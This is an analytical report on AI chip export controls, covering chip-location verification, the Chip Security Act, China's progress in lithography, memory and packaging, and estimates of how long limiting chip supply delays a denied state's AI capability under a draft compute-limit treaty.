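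None of this is expensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which should appear first on its Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is optional, so while honest owners can use it to show that their chips are where they should be, smugglers can leave it off. It would help much more if BIS made regular replies a condition of each export licence.

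Older chips are a harder problem because many are already abroad and their owners would have to agree to install new software. Scher and Thiergart therefore urge governments to start tracking resales of existing chips now, and to offer universities and small companies tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres, so that there are fewer sites to check.

### Where the Chip Security Act stands

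The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require some form of tracking for exported American AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

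The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Instead of requiring signals from the chip, the department could choose periodic audits or accept statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording does leave that gap, and the Super Micro indictment suggests that people would use it. The department could close the gap in its own rules.

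The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's work on location software makes Foster's account plausible. The association's claim that the requirements are untested is stronger, since no one has yet run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

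### Which remedies need the host state's help?

The effectiveness ratings below come from Avellar and Grunewald. The last column is a judgement about what each remedy would require from the state where the chips are.

| Remedy | Effectiveness | Help needed from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on export documents | Low | None for the first sale, but access to company records for resales |
| Checks on customers | Medium | Little, if ownership records are public |
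| Audits of cloud companies | Medium | Access to the data centre's records |
| Video inspections | Medium | Permission, and an owner willing to show the site |
| On-site inspections | High | Permission for inspectors to enter |
| Random return requests | High | Permission for chips to leave the country quickly |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | None, unless it blocks the signals |

Under an agreement, most of these checks would take place in Parties, because the MIRI draft would forbid sales to non-parties by default. Smugglers would have to get their chips from a Party's data centres or distributors, and the treaty could require that Party to admit inspectors and open its company records. Malaysia and Singapore have no such obligation to the United States today. Remote access would be even easier to control, because the state hosting the data centre can inspect it or shut it down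 even if the customer's government objects.

If China joined the agreement, it would have to close the market where dozens of dealers now openly sell smuggled chips, and investigators could routinely match its import records against other countries' export records. If it stayed out, it would remain the largest market for smuggled chips, and smugglers might also sell from there to other states outside the agreement.

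A state outside the agreement can refuse every inspection on its own territory. Under a plan like Belfield's, suppliers could respond by refusing to sell it more chips. They would have no such leverage over chips it had already smuggled in, which its engineers could run on a closed network where they would never reply to location checks. Suppliers could infer from the missing replies that the chips had been diverted, but not where they were or what they were being used for.

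## Can a state cut off from suppliers build its own AI chip industry?

Smuggled and rented chips come from fabs that the supplier states can influence. A state that made its own chips would escape that influence, so supplier control depends on how hard it is to build a chip industry without foreign help. China is the best test because it has firms working on every step from design to packaging, a large home market, and a government that will pay for substitutes long before they make commercial sense. If China finds a step hard, any other state outside the agreement would probably fail at it.

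China is not completely cut off, though. Its fabs still run largely on imported machines, and many of its 2026 chips contain foreign memory, so it makes more chips now than it could without foreign suppliers.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first buyers would be the large Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

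Aishengna has taken in engineers from two older efforts. One is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which has worked on lithography since 2002. The other is Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, which began testing a prototype in 2025. Reuters' source said the new machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). If ASML and Aishengna both keep to their plans, Chinese output will rise from about 4% of ASML's to about 12%. Some critical parts of the Chinese machine still come from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers have held back production this year. Japan could therefore slow Aishengna down by restricting parts as well as whole machines.

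At 20 machines a year, China would take 15 years to replace the 300 or so imported immersion machines in its fabs. For now, the domestic machines are mostly insurance in case the Netherlands stops all sales and servicing. China would then have a small domestic source to build on.

### Does the news contradict the forecast for the mid-2030s?

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, had estimated in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that China would have its own commercial-scale immersion DUV lithography in the mid-2030s. It estimated the date in two ways, both based on how long the technology took to mature elsewhere.

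One way to estimate when SMEE's machines could support commercial 7-nanometre production is to assume that SMEE progresses as fast as the industry did. The industry took 30 years, from the first DUV machine for research in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion DUV in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so it would reach that point in 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machine that each firm sold (ASML in 1991, SMEE in 2011) gives 27 years and a date of 2038.

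The forecast's other method compares individual machines, treating Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped a model suited to 7-nanometre chips eight years later, and TSMC began making those chips commercially eleven years after 2007. At the same pace, China would reach these milestones in 2033 and 2036. Both methods give later dates for EUV.

| Milestone | From the industry's history | From comparing machines |
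|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV making 7-nanometre chips at large scale | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV making 5-nanometre chips at large scale | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

ChinaTechNews presented the July news as an embarrassment for this forecast, but limited production doesn't contradict it. The forecast is about Chinese machines making 7-nanometre chips in large commercial quantities, and five machines that still need testing are well short of that. The AI Futures Project also already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna has reached that level in 2026, the second method gives

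2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032, or 2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035.

Taken at face value, then, the news brings the forecast forward by one year.

Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about China. They expect it to start making immersion machines in high volume in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Fabs might then need several more years to make 7-nanometre chips with those machines, so both forecasts could be right.

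The AI Futures Project's forecast relies heavily on ASML's track record, but ASML's pace depended partly on its customers. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips when phone companies wanted them, which may have been later than the machines allowed. China has a stronger motive to hurry, and it knows which designs worked. It has also recruited former ASML employees and can take apart the machines it owns. The project adds that AI could speed up the research, but does not estimate by how much.

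Lithography machines improve through long use on real wafers, but many Chinese fabs can still buy better machines from ASML than from Chinese suppliers, which is a reason to expect slower progress. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has made no commercial sales of it since. A group of Chinese academics and chip executives has proposed that the five-year plan running to 2030 include a target of building a trial production line for 7-nanometre chips using only Chinese equipment. If China met that target, large-scale production in the early 2030s would be plausible.

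### What separates an EUV light source from a working fab

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had built a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand through intermediaries.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says 90% of it is Chinese-made. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the system is three to five years from mass production. Even if the company meets that schedule, it will have a light source for sale around 2030, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

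It is also a weak one. ASML's first EUV machines for volume production, in 2017, had sources of about 250 watts. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so with 15 watts each exposure takes

250 ÷ 15 ≈ 17 times as long.

The source has to be powerful because most of its light never reaches the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light, so only about 3% (0.7^10) is left after ten mirrors. The source must also keep up its output for months while molten tin splashes inside it. Li lists power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems.

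To turn a light source into a scanner, a company needs mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometre and tables that move the wafer and the pattern at high speed without losing alignment. It also needs masks and light-sensitive chemicals designed for EUV, and the AI Futures Project finds that Chinese firms have barely begun research on the chemicals. ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world in their fields, whereas China's suppliers have mostly grown out of university and state research programmes.

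A state that builds a working EUV scanner may still be years from making chips with it commercially. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 and a full prototype in 2010, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019. In between, TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in ASML, ran its machines on real wafers and reported problems. TrendForce (2025) argues that taking a machine apart can't give China this feedback from large-scale production. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV, but neither brought a machine to market.

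A private chipmaker ultimately needs to make a profit, which requires a scanner that runs most of the day and chips that mostly work. A government can subsidise losses, but if a machine finishes few wafers and few of the chips on them work, even a large subsidy buys little computing power.

Experts mostly expect all this to take at least a decade. UBS sees no viable Chinese EUV machine within ten years, and the specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) were similarly doubtful. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-funded projects have to show results.

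Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML's machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so a Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 might not enter commercial use until the late 2030s. A different kind of light source could change the timetable. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on one that uses a particle accelerator, but that work is also at an early stage.

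### Other machines and chemicals

Chinese firms do better in etching and deposition. They now outsell the American firm KLA in both categories, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). This is not hard to do, because KLA mainly sells inspection machines, but Chinese fabs have clearly begun to buy domestic tools in quantity. Naura, the best-known Chinese toolmaker, sells both etching and deposition machines.

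Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before printing, is a less obvious weakness. Chinese producers supply under 1% of the photoresist for the main types of DUV machine, and Japan is the leading foreign source. A fab uses photoresist every day and can't stockpile it for years because it deteriorates. Withholding it would affect even a state that owned hundreds of lithography machines. But this would also stop the production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so suppliers would probably do it only as a last resort.

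### Logic chips at SMIC

SMIC makes the logic for Huawei's newest AI chips without EUV. Its best process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it in a Huawei phone chip and described it as an improved version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for Rubin, its next generation of chips.

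Yield, the share of chips that work, depends on size as well as on the process. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. At the same rate of defects, the yields for larger dies would be

665 square millimetres: 0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%

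400 square millimetres: 0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%.

Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, as does its successor, the Ascend 950. The 950's dies are smaller, probably because Huawei can no longer count on TSMC's dies and has to get more working ones from each SMIC wafer.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ widely. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported fewer than 20,000 in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Such figures are normally monthly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast 45,000 a month at SMIC alone by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The two sources may define "advanced" differently, or SMIC may have expanded more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected. Hua Hong adds little so far, and heise's *China's #2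 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei could manage even with Nikkei's figure. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% work, that is about 50 dies, or enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so it would need

1,070,000 ÷ 25 ≈ 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month.

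At a 20% yield, it would need about 6,200 a month. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone chips and AI chips for other Chinese designers, but logic production is probably not what limits Huawei now.

Production is slow, however. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). The longer cycle also delays improvements, because engineers have to wait longer to see whether a change worked.

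China's plans for 2030 depend more on lithography. Nikkei's sources mention a further 500,000 advanced wafers a month by then. By the earlier figures for ASML's machines, one machine running nonstop could print about 2,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, so this would take at least 250 machines. Aishengna could not supply that many by 2030 at 20 a year. China would have to import machines or use some that now make simpler chips.

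A Chinese telecoms expert also names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity has reached 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers used for advanced chips, and most of them are for older processes.

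### High-bandwidth memory at CXMT

HBM supply is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks from abroad before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year and then depend on smugglers and two Chinese producers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

Reports disagree about whether CXMT has started making modern HBM in volume. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites Korean industry sources who say CXMT was starting to mass-produce HBM3 in eight-layer stacks this year. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that found CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. According to DIGITIMES, CXMT plans to finish developing the next version, HBM3E, in 2027, three to four years behind SK Hynix and its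 peers.

Epoch AI takes a middle view and estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. It believes Huawei designed its products around the HBM shortage. The Ascend 950PR uses ordinary memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT uses HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei markets the 950PR for the stage when a model processes a user's question, which needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating the answer.

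Prices support the view that memory is scarce. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the September price, it does about six times as much.

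### Packaging

Packaging is China's strongest step after design. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, in which a machine joins two pieces of silicon by their copper contacts without solder. Nobody has published Huawei's packaging yields, and Epoch AI assumes 80% of packages succeed.

Huawei hopes to use packaging to make up for its lack of EUV. It plans to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that the same area holds twice as many transistors. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to extend the technique to Ascend chips in 2030.

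Large dies make stacking much harder, because a stack works only if both dies work. At the defect rate assumed above, about half of all stacks of two phone dies would work, but only 1–2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could test dies first and stack only the good ones, but it would still throw away most of its silicon. A large AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, which has to escape through the upper die.

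| Step | Foreign inputs still in use | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML's machines and servicing, Japanese parts and photoresist | Few Chinese machines, none proven in volume production |
| Etching and deposition | American and Japanese machines | Precision on the most advanced processes |
| Logic | ASML's machines, leftover TSMC dies | Low yield and slow production |
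| HBM | Korean stacks, stockpiled or smuggled | CXMT's volume and yield |
| Packaging | European bonding machines | Large packages and stacked logic |

### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. On paper an Ascend 950 performs about 0.505 as much arithmetic as an H100, and a 910C about 0.79 as much, so

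(1,070,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s because each chip is much more powerful than an H100. Huawei's share shrinks further when chips with foreign memory are excluded.

| Huawei chips counted, 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
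| Only those with memory probably made in China | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |

Other Chinese firms also make AI chips. Cambricon was aiming to produce 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC wafers and scarce HBM. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at 80%, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Foreign firms other than Nvidia make AI chips as well, so China's share of world production is smaller than a comparison with Nvidia alone suggests.

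Calculations based on specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications imply 79%. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software should improve as more Chinese firms use it.

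Huawei is more competitive when it connects many chips. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in late 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei's system could do as much arithmetic as about 4,100 H100s. If it ran as efficiently as the MIRI draft treaty assumes, it would exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. In practice it would be less efficient, because data travelling between distant chips shares connections that can become congested.

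### What China could produce by 2030

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year, and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The cause of the gap would change over those two years. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects ratios of 11 and 9:

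2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99.

Withholding HBM from China is most effective now, because HBM would later become far less scarce. Withholding EUV then becomes relatively more important, because the weakness of each Chinese chip would matter much more. Nvidia's chips will gain from TSMC's better processes, which need EUV, while SMIC remains roughly where it is.

Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, which is less than a fifth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028 but 14–20 times what Huawei makes today. The estimate also assumes that SMIC could supply enough logic chips, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

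### Could Russia, India, Iran or the Gulf states do the same?

No other state likely to stay outside an agreement is close to China in chipmaking. Russia's most advanced factories make chips at around 90 nanometres, and TSMC made Russian-designed processors until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025, Russian engineers announced a lithography machine that prints 350-nanometre features, a size the leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. Iran has no advanced fab, and sanctions have kept out most modern chipmaking equipment.

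India has many chip designers. Its first big commercial fab, which the Tata group is building with the Taiwanese firm Powerchip, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, using imported machines. India has signed Pax Silica, so its government seems to prefer having access to foreign technology over building everything itself.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, but they buy their AI chips abroad. Abu Dhabi's investment fund Mubadala is the main owner of GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker. This gives Abu Dhabi little independence, because GlobalFoundries' fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and the company stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018.

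Old processes are not entirely harmless if the limit on AI is low. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, came from a 28-nanometre process and did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Matching the arithmetic of 100 H100s would take

100 × 1,979 ÷ 92 ≈ 2,150 of these chips.

That chip could run models but not train them, and a training chip made on the same process would be slower. Even if it were ten times slower, a fab could make the 21,500 chips needed from a few hundred wafers. The state would still have to design the chip, write its software, and connect thousands of slow chips with little memory, which would take years. But a country with an ordinary 28-nanometre fab might eventually exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP with its own hardware, which supports the MIRI draft's decision to control machines for making 28-nanometre chips as well as newer ones. A run of 10^27 FLOP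 in the same time would take a thousand times as many chips, more than 20 million, which is hardly realistic.

### Would China supply them?

If China stayed outside an agreement, other states outside it could ask China for chips. The American Enterprise Institute judges that China produces far fewer chips than its own AI firms need to serve users worldwide, so exports would worsen those firms' shortage by an amount that depends on the size of the order.

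A state would need about 2,000 Ascend 950s to match 1,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The chips would cost about $74 million at the September price for a 950DT and make up 0.13% of Huawei's output in 2026. To match 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in four months, the state would need 198,000 chips. If they were all 950DTs, they would make up over 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China is unlikely to sell that many while its own firms are short of them.

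Chinese toolmakers might also sell etching and deposition machines, but for years they will have no immersion lithography machines to spare. Many governments may not need this hardware, because they can run an existing model instead of training their own. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek publish the weights of capable models, and running one takes far fewer chips than training one.

If China joined the agreement, the states still outside would lose this supplier and would start from 28 nanometres or worse. The treaty would have to apply the same rules to Aishengna, Naura and CXMT as to ASML, Applied Materials and SK Hynix. It would also have to address China's domestic production, because a rule on exports would not cover a Chinese machine delivered to a Chinese fab. Without inspections, China could continue to build an independent industry as a member and leave later with less to lose.

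If China stayed outside the agreement, controlling suppliers could not keep its training runs within even a 10^27 FLOP limit. Huawei can make 121,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 with Chinese HBM, and on the MIRI draft's assumptions about efficiency, these could complete a run of that size in a little over three months. For the next two years, slowing China's growth in computing power beyond that level depends mainly on keeping foreign HBM out. After that, it depends on whether China can get EUV machines or import more immersion machines, and on whether Japan and the Netherlands continue to supply the parts, chemicals and repairs that Chinese fabs use every day.

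## How long does control of supply keep a state behind?

China will probably depend on foreign lithography machines well into the 2030s, yet its best AI models are only months behind American ones. These periods differ so much because the suppliers' monopoly affects AI indirectly, by making chips scarce in the denied state. The shortage slows the state's developers down, but they can partly make up for it with better methods, or by using and copying other people's models.

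| What lasts | China in late 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The suppliers' monopoly | Forecasts put large-scale Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s or later | Chinese machines and memory good enough to replace imports |
| The shortage of computing power | China has roughly a tenth to a seventh of the world's total | Imports, smuggling, rented chips or home production |
| The lag in AI capability | Mostly four to nine months | Better methods, published models or copying |

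Members of an agreement want to stop dangerous systems from appearing, so they would care most about the lag in capability. A long monopoly is of little use to them if it produces only a short lag.

### How short of computing power is China?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. They rented just over a million abroad. Chinese companies made about 900,000, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from legal imports and smuggling. Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9%. Epoch AI reached a similar figure from customs records, estimating that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

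Each Chinese developer faces more difficulty than national totals suggest, because many firms share the country's chips. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total at around 5 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2.

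The shortage will probably last for several years unless the United States sells China many more chips. American developers are still expanding quickly, with spending on computing growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as China supplied at home, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

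### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new Chinese model and finding when an equally capable American one came out. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's centre for testing AI, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On hacking tasks, it matched an American model only four months older.

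A single result can give a very different impression of how far behind a state is. In July 2026 the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of building web pages. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had nearly erased the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much worse at hacking than the newest American models.

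By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best Chinese model on a widely used index but ranked only 12th overall, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the index had switched to harder software and research tasks in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so most of its fall came from the change of test. 祁 still thinks the new version better reflects what advanced models are for.

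The choice of test also explains how China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) could report a gap of only about 3% in October. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 100% on a set of school mathematics problems, but 42% and 78% on rewriting programs in another language. A small percentage gap may only mean that the questions were too easy to separate the models.

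The lag may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that it could widen through 2027. All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out any that companies haven't released.

### How much of the lag do the controls explain?

A simple calculation shows what lag to expect from a shortage of chips alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers also learn to get the same result from less computing, by a factor of two to six each year. If that factor is three, the leaders' effective computing power grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. A follower that uses equally good methods and grows just as fast, but has only a fraction *f* of the leaders' chips, is behind by

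ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(15) years.

A state with an eighth of the chips would be 2.08 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.77 years behind, or about nine months. The measured lag is close to this, so a shortage of chips could explain all of it.

But export controls did not cause the whole shortage. Chinese AI firms also have less money to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals in any case. In the calculation above, each doubling of China's computing power would shorten the lag by

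ln(2) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years, or three months.

The controls account for about three months of China's lag if they have halved the computing power it would otherwise have, and about six months if they have cut it to a quarter. Nobody knows how much they have cut it. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first broad controls, so it doesn't show how large the lag was before them.

The controls may also have set China back more than the lag suggests, because Chinese developers have worked hard to offset them. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts credit some of China's progress to greater efficiency. American firms also reportedly use AI more and more to improve AI. If this speeds up their research, a seven-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it used to.

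For states other than China, the lag is longer even without controls. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

### When could a denied state reach today's level?

Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, developers need only 1/*g*^*t* of the original amount. A state that has a fraction *f* of what the capability requires today, and never gets another chip, can therefore reach it after

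*t* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

If the state has a hundredth of the computing power it needs and *g* is 3, it must wait 4.61 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

Most estimates of *g* are near that value. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5. But the similarity of these estimates may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and warns against trusting the specific numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less computing, and its results varied enormously.

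*The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The upper figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The median from the same data is 16, and the post forecasts a factor of about 20 for the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One reader of the full post thought the cost of reaching a benchmark score could plausibly fall by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but that this overstated the improvement in methods.

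That objection matters less for a denied state, which would use any shortcut it could find, including better data and the outputs of other models. Its waiting time might therefore be closer to those in the lower rows of this table.

| Yearly fall in requirement (*g*) | Wait with 1/8 of today's need | Wait with 1/100 | Wait with 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
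| 6 | 1.2 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 8 months | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 6 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The last column also shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what now requires 10^27. If a treaty set its limit at 10^24 FLOP, runs at that limit would reach this point in about six years at the usual estimate of *g*, or a little over two years at MIRI's estimate.

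A state with few chips might benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones: the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds that finding new methods takes computing power. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A state denied chips would therefore make fewer discoveries, though it could still read about those made elsewhere.

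### Why reaching today's level is not the same as catching up

While the denied state waits, the leaders move on. Take again the state with a hundredth of the leaders' chips and no new supply. Better methods raise its effective computing power threefold a year, while the leaders' grows 15-fold. Each year it covers only

ln(3) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.41

of the ground that the leaders cover, so it falls another seven months behind. It starts 1.7 years behind the leaders. When it reaches today's level after 4.2 years, it is 4.2 years behind them.

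Falling requirements are therefore another reason supplier control is better at preserving a lead than at enforcing a fixed limit. An agreement that halted large training runs would stop the leaders too, so the denied state would close the gap by reaching today's level. Suppliers could delay that only for the periods in the table.

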